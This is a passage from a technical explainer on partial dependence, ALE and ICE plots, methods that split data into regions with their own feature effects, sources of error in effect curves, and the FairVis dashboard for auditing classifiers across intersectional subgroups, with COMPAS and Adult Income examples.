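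Grömping replies that the same reasoning would justify M-plots. That goes too far, because an ALE curve is always flat for a feature the model doesn't use, as in the x₂² example, while an M-plot may not be. But Grömping is right that an ALE curve describes the model and the data together. Molnar argues in his chapter that ALE's way of dividing up an interaction is unintuitive but not necessarily wrong, because there is no single correct way to do it when features are correlated.

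A partial dependence (PD) plot shows how the average prediction would change if the feature varied independently of all the others. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot shows how predictions respond to small changes in the feature among cases that already have about that value. PD plots address a simpler question, but they are trustworthy only if the model predicts well for combinations of feature values it may never have seen.

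Grömping acknowledges that PD plots have "a severe extrapolation problem" with flexible models, and a forest in the same paper illustrates it. With a correlation of −0.9, the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat, although the true curve rises steadily. The ALE curve was also wrong at both ends, but it rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range, where most of the data were.

### A feature unrelated to the outcome

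People who defend M-plots want to know which features carry information about the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied features that are unrelated to the outcome but still improve a model's predictions. For example, to find out how much flour is in a bowl on a kitchen scale, you subtract the weight of the bowl from the total. The bowl's weight is unrelated to the flour's, but you need it to correct the scale's reading.

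In the simplest version, the outcome z is either −1 or 1. The first feature is x₁ = z + noise, and the second, x₂, is the noise alone. A model can recover z exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, even though x₂ alone predicts z no better than guessing. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable.

The average of x₁ is zero, so the PD plot for x₂ is the line −v, which suggests a strong negative effect. The M-plot is flat at zero because, among cases with x₂ = v, the model's prediction is (z + v) − v = z, and z is equally often −1 and 1. Wilming and colleagues did not test ALE plots, but this model is additive, so the ALE curve would slope downwards like the PD curve.

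Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that people often assume such an association when they read that a feature is important. Of the PD plot and the M-plot, only the M-plot meets that standard here. A steep PD curve doesn't show that a feature is associated with the outcome, because a model can give a suppressor more than twice as much weight as the feature that is actually informative about the outcome.

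Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, aim instead to describe how features "mathematically affect the predictions". By that standard the slope is correct, because the model does subtract x₂. If a sensor started misreporting x₂, the predictions would change, and you could not anticipate this from the flat M-plot.

### Choosing a plot in practice

Correlation between features does not always make PD and ALE plots visibly different. Apley trained a boosted tree model on 30,162 complete records from the Adult data and plotted the effects of age, education and working hours with both methods. The plots were nearly identical. Both showed the predicted chance of a high income rising until about age 50 and then declining, and the largest jumps for education came with bachelor's and higher degrees. The ALE plots took about nine seconds each and the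 PD plots about nine minutes.

Molnar's chapter reports similar experiences and, as a rule of thumb, recommends the PD plot because it is easier to interpret, unless the features are correlated and the PD and ALE curves differ noticeably. In that case, it recommends the ALE plot. The rule is sensible for flexible models, but it does not explain why the curves differ. The PD curve may include bad predictions for cases unlike any in the data, or the features may interact, which would make the curves differ even for a perfect model.

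Grömping suggests two ways to investigate. The first is to add ICE curves with dots at the real values, as Goldstein and colleagues did. The second is a stratified PD plot, which groups the cases by the correlated feature and draws a separate PD curve for each group, only over the values that occur in it. Grömping tried the stratified plot on a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars, whose engine size and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. Predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine size among the 20% of cars with the least horsepower, but hardly at all among the 20% with the most.

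A model's behaviour away from the data sometimes matters. Molnar's chapter describes a model that adds two correlated features together, except in one corner with no data, where it always predicts 2. That corner causes sudden jumps in the PD plots, while the ALE plots are straight lines. The jumps are a distraction if such cases never occur, but they may be the only warning if the model will be used on a different population. In that situation, the chapter recommends simulating the expected data and making the ALE plot from those. A reassuring PD plot also doesn't prove that a model behaves well on real cases, since someone can make the plot look neutral when the model is not.

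Grömping also warns against trusting flexible models' predictions for people who are unusual compared with the training data. No plot can fix this, because the training data contains little or no information about such people.

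## What do averaging and limited data hide in these curves?

A PD or ALE curve can mislead even when extrapolation is not a problem. Both curves are averages, so opposite effects on different people can cancel out. They are also estimates, so a different sample of cases would give a somewhat different curve.

### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a model predicts x₁ when a second feature, x₂, is positive, and −x₁ when it is not. If x₂ is positive in half the cases, the PD curve for x₁ at any value v is

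PD(v) = ½ × v + ½ × (−v) = 0.

The partial dependence plot is a flat line, as it would be for a feature the model ignores. But half of the ICE curves rise with a slope of 1 and half fall with a slope of −1, forming an X. If the two features are unrelated, the ALE curve is flat too, because each bin contains about as many increases as decreases.

Goldstein and colleagues showed that averaging can hide a feature's effect. They simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature had a slope of 5 or −5, depending on the sign of another feature, and trained boosted trees on the data. The PD curve suggested that the feature hardly mattered, but a scatter plot of the data showed that it did.

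Exact cancellation is unusual, but partial cancellation can hide just as much. If the slope is 1 for 90% of cases and −1 for the other 10%, the PD curve has a slope of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This looks like a slightly weaker version of the majority's effect and doesn't show that the effect is reversed for 10% of cases.

Centred ICE curves make such differences easier to see. In the Boston housing data, Goldstein and colleagues found that the PD curve for the age of an area's homes was nearly flat. When they centred the ICE curves at the lowest age, they saw that predicted prices rose with age in some areas and fell in others. The differences reached about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices mostly rose with age where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell where they had fewer.

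They also plotted the slopes of the ICE curves, which shows where along the feature's range the effects diverge. The slopes were all close to zero below about 60 on the age scale, but above that some were positive and others negative.

### When the second feature is sex or race

Cancellation can hide unequal treatment from someone who is looking for it. Imagine a model that predicts the chance of a high income from sex and parenthood, for a population in which half the people are women and half are parents:

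| | Parent | Not a parent | PD value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Man | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| **PD value** | **30%** | **30%** | |

A mother gets a prediction 10 percentage points lower than a father who differs from her only in sex, but the single-feature PD plots don't show this. The plot for sex has two equal bars, and so does the plot for parenthood, so an auditor who looked only at these plots would conclude that the model uses neither feature. A PD plot for both features together would show all four predictions, but the auditor would have to know which pair to plot. For this reason, Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend ICE plots, two-feature plots or separate PD plots for each value of a second feature as routine checks.

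The Adult data has 14 features, which form 91 possible pairs, and an effect can depend on more than one other feature. Several methods therefore search for the groups automatically.

### Splitting the data into regions

VINE, the program that Britton introduced, first clusters ICE curves that have similar slopes, then looks for a simple rule that describes each cluster, such as "temperature above 20 degrees". To find the rule, it trains a decision tree with a single split to distinguish the cluster's members from all other cases. It then merges clusters whose rules are nearly the same and draws one average curve for each remaining cluster.

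Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, object that VINE requires the user to choose the number of clusters, and that the rules for different clusters can overlap. When they ran VINE with five clusters on a simulated example, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves with different shapes.

The paper's method, REPID, searches for the rules directly. It tries every way of splitting the cases into two groups by one of the other features, and keeps the split that makes the ICE curves within each group most alike. It then splits each group in the same way, and each resulting region has its own PD curve.

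The four people from the income example show how this works. REPID first centres each ICE curve by subtracting the curve's own average, so that only its shape matters:

| Person | Degree | Over 40 hours | At 25 | At 45 | At 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | no | yes | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carla | yes | yes | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| David | no | no | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **−15** | **15** | **0** |

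Every curve is 5 points from the average at ages 25 and 45. The squared distances add up to 50 per person, or 200 in total. Splitting the four by working hours pairs Ben with Carla and Ana with David. Each pair has the same average curve as all four together, so the total is still 200. Splitting by degree puts identical curves together, and the total drops to zero. REPID would therefore split by degree and draw two PD curves, one twice as steep as the other.

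Herbinger and colleagues tried REPID on a random forest that predicts which of 891 Titanic passengers survived. The overall PD curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the data into regions, mainly by sex, ticket class and fare, which removed 64% of the spread among the curves. The predicted chance of survival dropped steeply between childhood and the age of 20 to 30 for men in the middle and lower classes, but was high at every age for women with expensive tickets or in the upper classes.

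REPID handles one feature at a time, so each feature can end up with different regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that works for several features at once. GADGET can also use ALE curves, which makes it more suitable for correlated features.

They tested GADGET on data about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. They trained a model to reproduce its ratings of 3,373 Black and White defendants as high or low risk from their age, number of prior crimes, seriousness of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the model predicted slightly higher risk for Black defendants than for White ones, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants at about age 32, then by prior crimes, which removed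 86% of the spread.

The gaps by ethnicity and gender were small among younger defendants with many prior crimes and older ones with few. They were larger among younger defendants with few prior crimes and older ones with many, so the overall averages had understated them. This finding is about a model that imitates COMPAS, not COMPAS itself. The analysis also does not use data on who reoffended, so it cannot show whether the model was wrong more often about one group.

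REPID and GADGET choose one split at a time, so they can miss an effect that depends on two other features jointly. Suppose a feature raises the prediction for women over 40 and men under 40, and lowers it by the same amount for everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, splitting by sex or age alone leaves rising and falling curves mixed in both halves. The search may stop there, although splitting by both would separate the curves perfectly.

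Methods that split the data into regions, such as GADGET, can also find regions that don't reflect a real interaction. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which x₁ interacted only with x₂, and x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂. GADGET split on x₃ as well, and sometimes on a fourth feature that had no effect. They therefore recommend first retraining the model many times on shuffled outcomes and checking whether the original model's ICE curves differ from one another more than the retrained models' curves do. With this test, GADGET almost always used only x₁ and x₂.

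### Four sources of error

A PD curve would vary from sample to sample even without interactions between features. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest on 100 cases with ten features, where the first feature had no effect on the outcome. They drew that feature's PD curve ten times for the same forest, using a new sample of cases each time, and then ten more times with a newly trained forest. The curves varied in both experiments, but a single plot would not have shown this variation.

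Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out how much each source contributes. They compare the plotted curve with the curve that a perfect model would have, one that always predicts the true average outcome for a case's features. At each point, the expected squared error is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

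- Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training sets. For example, a model may be too simple to follow a bend in the true relationship.
- Estimation bias is a systematic difference between the plotted curve and the model's own exact curve.
- Model variance comes from the training data, because a different training set would produce a different model.
- Estimation variance comes from averaging over a limited number of cases when drawing the curve.

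A PD plot has no estimation bias if it is computed from cases that were not used in training. With training cases, there is no theoretical guarantee that the bias is zero. An ALE plot has some estimation bias either way, because its bins have a finite width and some may be empty.

Each point on a PD plot is an average of ICE curves. If the curves have a variance of σ² at that point, the average of n independent curves has a variance of σ²/n. At age 45, the predictions for the four people are 70%, 40%, 80% and 30%, which have a variance of 425. In a sample of 400 people with the same spread, the PD value would have a typical error of √(425/400), or about 1 percentage point, and a sample four times as large would halve that error.

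Most of that spread comes from the different heights of the ICE curves. After centring, the values at age 45 are 20, 10, 20 and 10. Their variance is 25, and the typical error for 400 people falls to 0.25 points. If the features did not interact, all the centred curves would be identical and the estimation variance would be zero.

An ALE plot divides the n cases into K bins. If each bin holds the same number of cases, each average uses only n/K of them, so its variance is K/n times the variance of the differences in that bin. The curve adds up these averages and their errors. If the model is smooth, narrower bins also have smaller differences, which offsets much of the increase in variance. But tree-based models change in jumps, which are just as large in a narrow bin as in a wide one.

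### Training data or held-out data?

Developers disagree about which cases to use for these plots. Training data usually provide more cases, but a model may have overfitted them, meaning that it has learned their noise as well as the real pattern. Heiß and colleagues compared three options:

- They trained the model on all the cases and drew the curve from the same cases.
- They trained it on 80% of the cases and drew the curve from the other 20%.
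- They used cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, draws each model's curve from the part it has not seen, and averages the five curves.

They simulated data from three formulas, so they knew the true curves. The first was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. The second was a standard test formula with five relevant features, and the third came from the physics of interfering waves. Each data set also had two irrelevant features. They trained an additive model, made of smooth curves for single features and pairs, and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. They tuned one version of each model to predict well and made another overfit on purpose. They repeated every combination 30 times, with data sets of 1,250 and 10,000 cases.

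This table shows the variance of XGBoost's curves for x₁ in the second formula, with 1,250 cases:

| Model and curve | Training data | Held-out 20% | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, PD | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Tuned, ALE | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| Overfitted, PD | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| Overfitted, ALE | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

The held-out cases gave the highest variance in every row. The difference was largest for ALE, which had only 250 held-out cases for about 100 bins, or two or three per bin. For the overfitted model, the estimation variance of the PD curve was 0.0029 with the training data and 0.0146 with the held-out data. This fivefold increase is what the 1/n rule predicts for a fifth as many cases. The estimation variance of the same model's ALE curve rose from about 0.60 to 3.14. The models in the held-out column were also trained on fewer cases, which increased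 their model variance.

Computing PD curves on training data caused little of the feared bias. For the tuned XGBoost model on the first formula with 10,000 cases, the bias of the curve for x₁ was 0.414 with training data, 0.420 with held-out data and 0.422 with cross-validation.

That bias was large for all three options and matters more than the choice between them. With 1,250 cases, the mean squared error of this PD curve was 0.28 on training data, compared with 0.005 for the tuned additive model. On held-out data it was 0.30, with about 0.29 of that from bias. Extrapolation is the likely reason, since the two features had a correlation of 0.9. The ALE curve for the same XGBoost model had an error of 0.016 against its own true curve.

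Molnar and colleagues recommend measuring a curve's uncertainty by redrawing it many times, either with new samples for the same model or with newly trained models. The spread of the results can be shown as a band around the curve. But repetition does not reveal bias. In the XGBoost example, the PD curves typically differed from one another by about 0.11, while their average was about 0.54 from the truth. A band based on their spread would have been narrow but far from the truth. Such a band also does not measure the model's confidence in its predictions.

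### Which data to use

Heiß and colleagues conclude that drawing PD and ALE curves from training data is safe and often better than using a small held-out set. They recommend cross-validation, especially for models that may be overfitted. Their simulations covered only two kinds of model and a few features, and none drew the curves from a different population than the training data.

The advice also depends on what the curve is for. Heiß and colleagues measured how well it recovers the true relationship between a feature and the outcome, but someone auditing a lender's model wants to know what that model does, even if it is wrong. Cross-validation is unsuitable for this because it averages the curves of five other models. The auditor can instead reduce estimation variance by running the lender's model on more cases, which don't need true labels.

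None of this applies to accuracy or error rates, which still require held-out cases.

### A test of feature rankings

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the staff blog Bank Underground, Bank of England employees Cickovic and Serafino give a more pessimistic picture of PD plots. They tested four methods: PD plots; permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature reduces accuracy; and SHAP and LIME, which attribute individual predictions to features. They simulated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median correlation of about 0.20.

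They trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and used each method to rank the features by importance. They then compared the rankings with the true weights, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. Over 500 repetitions, agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some individual rankings were worse than random. Features with little or no true effect often appeared near the top.

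The test did not examine the shape of any PD curve. Ranking features with PD plots requires reducing each curve to a number, such as how much its height varies. The comparison with the true weights also combines errors in the model with errors in the PD plot's description of the model. If a model relies on the wrong one of two correlated features, a PD plot that describes the model correctly will still produce the wrong ranking. The results are therefore good evidence against using these rankings to learn what drives an outcome, but weaker evidence that PD plots misdescribe the model.

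Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting results for groups of related features, such as those about credit history, and studying how a model's output responds to planned "what if" changes in its inputs. An ICE curve is a simple version of the second idea, though it changes only one feature at a time.

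## How does FairVis help a user find subgroups that a model fails?

FairVis is a dashboard for comparing a model's performance across intersectional subgroups, which are groups of cases that share values of two or more features, such as Black women. Unlike PD and ALE plots, it can show where a model is wrong.

### Failures that single features hide

Cabrera and colleagues introduce the problem with a small invented data set. When they divide the cases by any single feature, the classifier's accuracy is between 67% and 72% in every group, so an auditor who checked each feature separately would see nothing unusual. But accuracy falls as low as 40% in one group when they divide the cases by several features at once.

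An example with 100 people shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of people the model is right about:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 25 (40%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Men | 25 of 25 (100%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Everyone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Accuracy is 70% for women, men, younger people and older people, but only 40% for younger women and older men. Averaging over the larger groups hides where the mistakes are concentrated, just as averaging hid opposite effects on the predictions in the PD plots for sex and parenthood.

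Exact cancellation isn't necessary if the failing group is small, because it then has little effect on the averages.

Checking every intersection by hand soon becomes impractical. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, studied 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, had scored in Broward County, Florida. They used five features: sex (two values), race (six), age (two), seriousness of the charge (two) and number of prior offences (three). A subgroup can fix each feature at one of its values or leave it open, which gives

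3 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 755 subgroups.

The 1 is the group that leaves every feature open, which is everyone. Only 15 of the 755 subgroups involve a single feature.

### Creating groups

FairVis does not run the model, so the user runs it beforehand and saves a table with each case's features, the model's output and the true label. The table should contain held-out cases. The user then runs a script that prepares suggested subgroups, and opens the result in a web browser.

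*Towards Responsible AI* (2022), a study of interfaces for investigating fairness, describes FairVis as four connected panels for data scientists auditing a model before deployment. Selecting a subgroup in one panel highlights it in the others.

The left panel has a histogram of each feature, showing how many cases have each value. The user also creates subgroups there. Ticking "race" and "sex" creates a subgroup for every combination of their values, while ticking particular values, such as "Black" and "female", creates only that subgroup. A subgroup can combine any number of features.

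### Comparing groups on ten measures

The middle panel shows the results as strip plots, one for each performance measure. Each subgroup is a short vertical line on the plot's horizontal scale, and another mark shows the average for the whole data set. When the user points at a subgroup in one plot, FairVis highlights it in all of them, so a group with good accuracy but poor recall is easy to spot. Clicking on a group pins it for closer study. The user can also hide groups below a chosen size with a slider, because rates computed from only a few cases are unreliable.

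Users can choose from ten measures, all of which come from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). A published audit of COMPAS supplies real counts to try them on. The news organisation ProPublica obtained risk scores from 1 to 10 for defendants in Broward County and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as a prediction that the person will reoffend, and treats a new arrest as reoffending. Its main comparison covers 7,214 defendants, including these two groups:

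| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |

The ten measures in FairVis would be:

| Measure | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 64% | 67% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 72% | 52% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 28% | 48% |
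| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 55% | 77% |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 37% | 41% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 65% | 71% |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN) | 35% | 29% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 67% | 55% |

COMPAS's accuracy differs by only 3 percentage points between Black and white defendants, but the types of mistakes differ. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a higher-risk score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people who reoffended, it gave a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

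Eight of the measures form pairs that add up to 100%: recall and the false negative rate, specificity and the false positive rate, precision and the false discovery rate, and negative predictive value and the false omission rate. The second strip plot in each pair mirrors the first and adds no new information. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Users can define more measures from the same four counts, but the counts leave out the model's probabilities, so these measures cannot show whether its confidence is justified.

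Cabrera and colleagues also considered a grid of scatter plots, one for each pair of measures. They decided against it partly because many of the patterns in such plots simply follow from how the measures are calculated.

### How FairVis suggests groups

For users who don't know which groups to check, the bottom panel displays cards describing groups that FairVis has found automatically. Users can sort the cards by any measure, for example to see the groups with the lowest accuracy first.

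The script finds these groups by clustering, which means putting similar cases together. It first converts the features to numbers with one-hot encoding. Each value of a feature gets its own column, which contains 1 for cases with that value and 0 for the others. For example, sex becomes a "female" column and a "male" column. If two cases differ on one categorical feature, they differ in two columns, which adds 2 to the squared distance between them.

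The script then runs a standard algorithm called K-means, where K is the number of clusters the user wants:

1. Choose K starting centres. FairVis uses a version called K-means++, which tends to choose centres that are far apart.
2. Assign each case to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the cases assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

Suppose there are only two features, sex and type of charge, and the columns are female, male, felony and misdemeanour. One centre is at (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), which means that 90% of its cases are women and 80% have felony charges. Another is at (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7). A woman with a felony charge is at (1, 0, 1, 0). Her squared distance from the first centre is

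0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10,

and from the second it is

0.64 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.49 = 2.26.

She therefore joins the first cluster. A larger K gives smaller, more specific clusters. Cabrera and colleagues also tried two algorithms that find dense regions of cases, but preferred K-means because it worked better on one-hot data and let users adjust K.

FairVis forms clusters without using the model's mistakes and measures performance only afterward, so it can rank the clusters by any measure. But it will find a failing group only if the group resembles a cluster. Chung and colleagues' program, Slice Finder, instead searches directly for groups with a high loss.

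K-means is particularly likely to miss a group defined by only two or three features, because it weights every feature equally. Suppose the Adult data has 14 categorical features and the model fails on wives. Two wives who match on sex, marital status and relationship but differ on the other 11 features are at a squared distance of 22, while a wife and a husband who differ only in sex and relationship are at a squared distance of 4. K-means would tend to separate the two wives and group the wife with the husband. Cabrera and colleagues mention clustering methods that use only some of the features as a possible improvement.

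### Describing a cluster with entropy

A group that the user creates has an exact definition, such as "Black and female". A cluster does not, so FairVis describes it by the features on which its members are most alike. To find them, it computes the entropy of each feature within the cluster:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Here p is the share of the cluster with a given value, and the sum runs over all the feature's values. In a cluster that is 99% male and 1% female, the entropy of sex is

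−(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08.

In a cluster that is half male and half female, it is

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1.

If everyone had the same sex, the entropy would be 0. The card lists the features from lowest to highest entropy and shows the most common value and a small histogram for each.

A feature can have low entropy in a cluster without being distinctive. In a data set where 95% of people were born in the United States and a third are women, a cluster might be 95% American-born and 80% female. Country of birth would have an entropy of 0.29 and sex 0.72, so FairVis would put country first, even though the cluster has the same share of American-born people as the whole data set and an unusually high share of women. Users can check for this by pinning the cluster, which overlays its histograms on those for the whole data set.

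These descriptions are also less precise than rules, since a cluster described as "female, married" may include some men and some unmarried women. Three data scientists interviewed for *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), a paper about a later tool for exploring subgroups, particularly valued clear-cut rules for explaining a model's behaviour to less technical colleagues. A FairVis user can get a rule by creating a group from the cluster's main features and checking whether the model does badly on that group too.

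### Finding similar groups

After finding a group with poor results, the user can look for similar groups. If a similar group has much better results, the features on which the two groups differ may help explain the problem. If its results are equally bad, the problem may affect a broader group that includes both.

To compare two clusters, FairVis uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For distributions P and Q, it is

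JS(P, Q) = entropy of the mixture − ½ × entropy of P − ½ × entropy of Q.

The mixture is the average of the two distributions. For the clusters that are 99% and 50% male, the mixture is 74.5% male and has an entropy of 0.82. The divergence for sex is therefore

0.82 − ½ × 0.08 − ½ × 1 = 0.28.

The divergence between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. (Cabrera and colleagues give these two values the wrong way round.) FairVis adds up the divergences for all the features, and the clusters with the smallest totals are the most similar.

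The method is less useful for comparing two groups that the user has defined, because the total only counts the features on which they differ. Black men and white women, for example, have no overlap on race or sex, so each of these features adds exactly 1. For user-defined groups, FairVis instead changes one or two of the defining values and looks for the most surprising changes in performance. With six racial categories and two sexes, changing one value for Black men gives six other groups: Black women and men of five other races.

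Cabrera and colleagues compare this to a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to a case that would change the model's answer. But FairVis compares groups of different people, whereas an ICE curve changes a feature of the same person. Black men and white men in the COMPAS data may also differ in age and criminal record, so a gap between them is not necessarily an effect of race on the model's output.

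### Comparing two groups side by side

The panel on the right compares the pinned group with whichever group the user is pointing at. It has a bar chart of the chosen measures, a table of the features that define or describe each group, and a chart of label balance, which is the share of each group whose true label is positive (also called the base rate). Label balance can explain puzzling results, such as high accuracy but very low recall in a group where almost everyone is truly negative.

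The feature histograms can suggest other explanations. Cabrera and colleagues imagine a group of white men who are all married, American and educated to high-school level, but some have positive labels and others negative. A model with only these features could not tell the men apart, so developers might need to record something else about them.

### The COMPAS demonstration

Cabrera and colleagues demonstrate FairVis with two examples about a hypothetical data scientist. In the first, she audits COMPAS, which she already suspects works differently for different races and sexes. She creates a subgroup for every combination of race and sex and sees accuracies from about 50% to 100%. The extremes may come from very small subgroups, since the data that Boxer and colleagues used include only 11 Native American defendants.

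She cares most about false positives, because they could keep people in jail who would not have reoffended. African-American men have the highest false positive rate, at 43%, compared with about 29% overall. ProPublica reported similar rates of 45% for Black defendants and 32% overall, and Boxer and colleagues found 44% for Black men.

Looking at race alone would have revealed most of the gap, though. In the analysis by Boxer and colleagues, the false positive rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for other men, a gap of 25 percentage points. For Black defendants of both sexes, it was 42%, compared with 20% for everyone else, a gap of 22 points.

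The data scientist then checks label balance and finds that almost 60% of the African-American men reoffended, compared with just over 40% of the Caucasian men. She decides that the model needs changing, partly because the groups' false positive rates differ by much more than their base rates. This comparison is a reason to investigate, but not a test of fairness, because a modest difference in base rates can produce a much larger difference in false positive rates.

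The base rates are probably too high as well. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica correctly removed non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years, but mistakenly kept reoffenders whom it could not follow for that long. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It does not affect the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend.

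Choosing race and sex also left out age, so the strip plot cannot show how the false positive rate varies with age. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) examined combinations of all three and found that the high false positive rate among African-American defendants was concentrated among younger ones. Nearly every group of defendants under 25 had a rate well above average. Boxer and colleagues likewise report a rate of 55% for people under 25 with felony charges and 29% for older people with such charges.

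### A group the user did not think of

The data scientist next sorts the suggested groups by false positive rate. The first few consist mainly of African-American men, but the fifth consists mostly of Caucasian women with felony charges. This group has 249 members and a false positive rate of 39%, and about 45% of its members reoffended.

This is a better example of what FairVis can add, because white defendants as a whole had a false positive rate of only 23% in ProPublica's analysis. An auditor who looked only at race would have had no reason to worry about them. Boxer and colleagues, using a different search method, found a rate of 38% for white women with felony charges and 21% for white women with misdemeanour charges. The 38% figure comes from 139 women who did not reoffend, close to the roughly 137 people implied by the FairVis figures. Both analyses use data from Broward County, so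 their agreement does not show that COMPAS makes the same mistakes elsewhere.

In the story, the data scientist thinks the group may have been too small to receive much weight in training, or the model may be too simple. FairVis cannot test either explanation. ProPublica's results suggest a third possibility, that COMPAS overestimates women's risk more generally. Women were 19% more likely than men to get a score above "low" after ProPublica controlled for race, age, criminal history, type of charge and actual reoffending. Among people whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. COMPAS's maker offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

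### The Adult Income demonstration

In the second story, the data scientist does not suspect any particular group. She wants to offer loan forgiveness to people with low incomes but doesn't know what people earn, so she trains a small neural network on the Adult data to predict income. The model's overall accuracy is 85%.

The histograms show that more than two thirds of the people are men. She groups them by sex and finds that accuracy is almost 10 percentage points higher for women, although precision and recall are higher for men. Base rates probably explain this, since only 11% of the women in Adult earn over $50,000.

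She then looks at the suggested groups in order of accuracy. The lowest accuracy is about 71%, for a group made up mainly of married women whose relationship is recorded as "wife". These women belong to the female group, which had looked better than average. How bad 71% is depends on the group's label balance, which determines the accuracy of giving everyone the same label.

To investigate, she creates groups of women by marital status and relationship. The least accurate of the similar groups contains 44 married women recorded as "own-child", meaning they are someone's child in the household. Fewer than 20% of them have a positive label. She suspects that the group's small size and skewed base rate cause the low accuracy, and plans to collect more data and try a more flexible model.

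The skewed base rate doesn't fully explain the low accuracy, because always answering "negative" would be right for more than 80% of these women. The model may be treating them like other married women, who may more often have high incomes. That would be a reason to examine the false positives before collecting more data. The low accuracy could also be partly due to chance, because the subgroup has only 44 women.

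### What Cabrera and colleagues did not test

The two stories show that FairVis can display useful comparisons, but not that people would find them without help. Cabrera and colleagues wrote both stories themselves and did not report a user study. By contrast, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own fairness dashboard with 70 people in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*.

Cabrera and colleagues say the suggested groups were often useful, but acknowledge that they had not measured this. A proper test would need data sets with known failing groups and a count of how many FairVis found. It would also need to count the suggested groups that the model does not fail, since sorting many clusters by accuracy always puts one at the top of the list, even if the model fails none of them.

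*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what such a test could look like. The researchers used data on 298,882 students to examine a scoring system that the government had relied on to choose which students to check for improper grants. Like FairVis, their tool clusters cases without being told which groups to protect, but it uses the chosen measure of bias to decide which cluster to split next. They formed the clusters with some of the data and used the rest to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

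The cluster most often labelled high-risk had more vocational students and more students living near their parents. Holstege and colleagues checked this cluster against national statistics on migration background, which the clustering had not used, and found that it matched the groups the system was known to disadvantage. This is evidence for their method but not for FairVis's, which forms clusters without using the model's results.

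FairVis works only with tabular data and with models that choose between two labels. A user can audit an image classifier by supplying a table of its predictions and the demographic features of the people pictured, but FairVis cannot display the images. It handles up to hundreds of thousands of cases but struggles with millions.

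## How can hidden subgroups be found without being fooled by chance?

Anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find one where the model looks bad, even if it works equally well for everybody. Suppose a data set has five features with four values each. Leaving a feature open counts as a fifth option, so there are

5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 subgroups.

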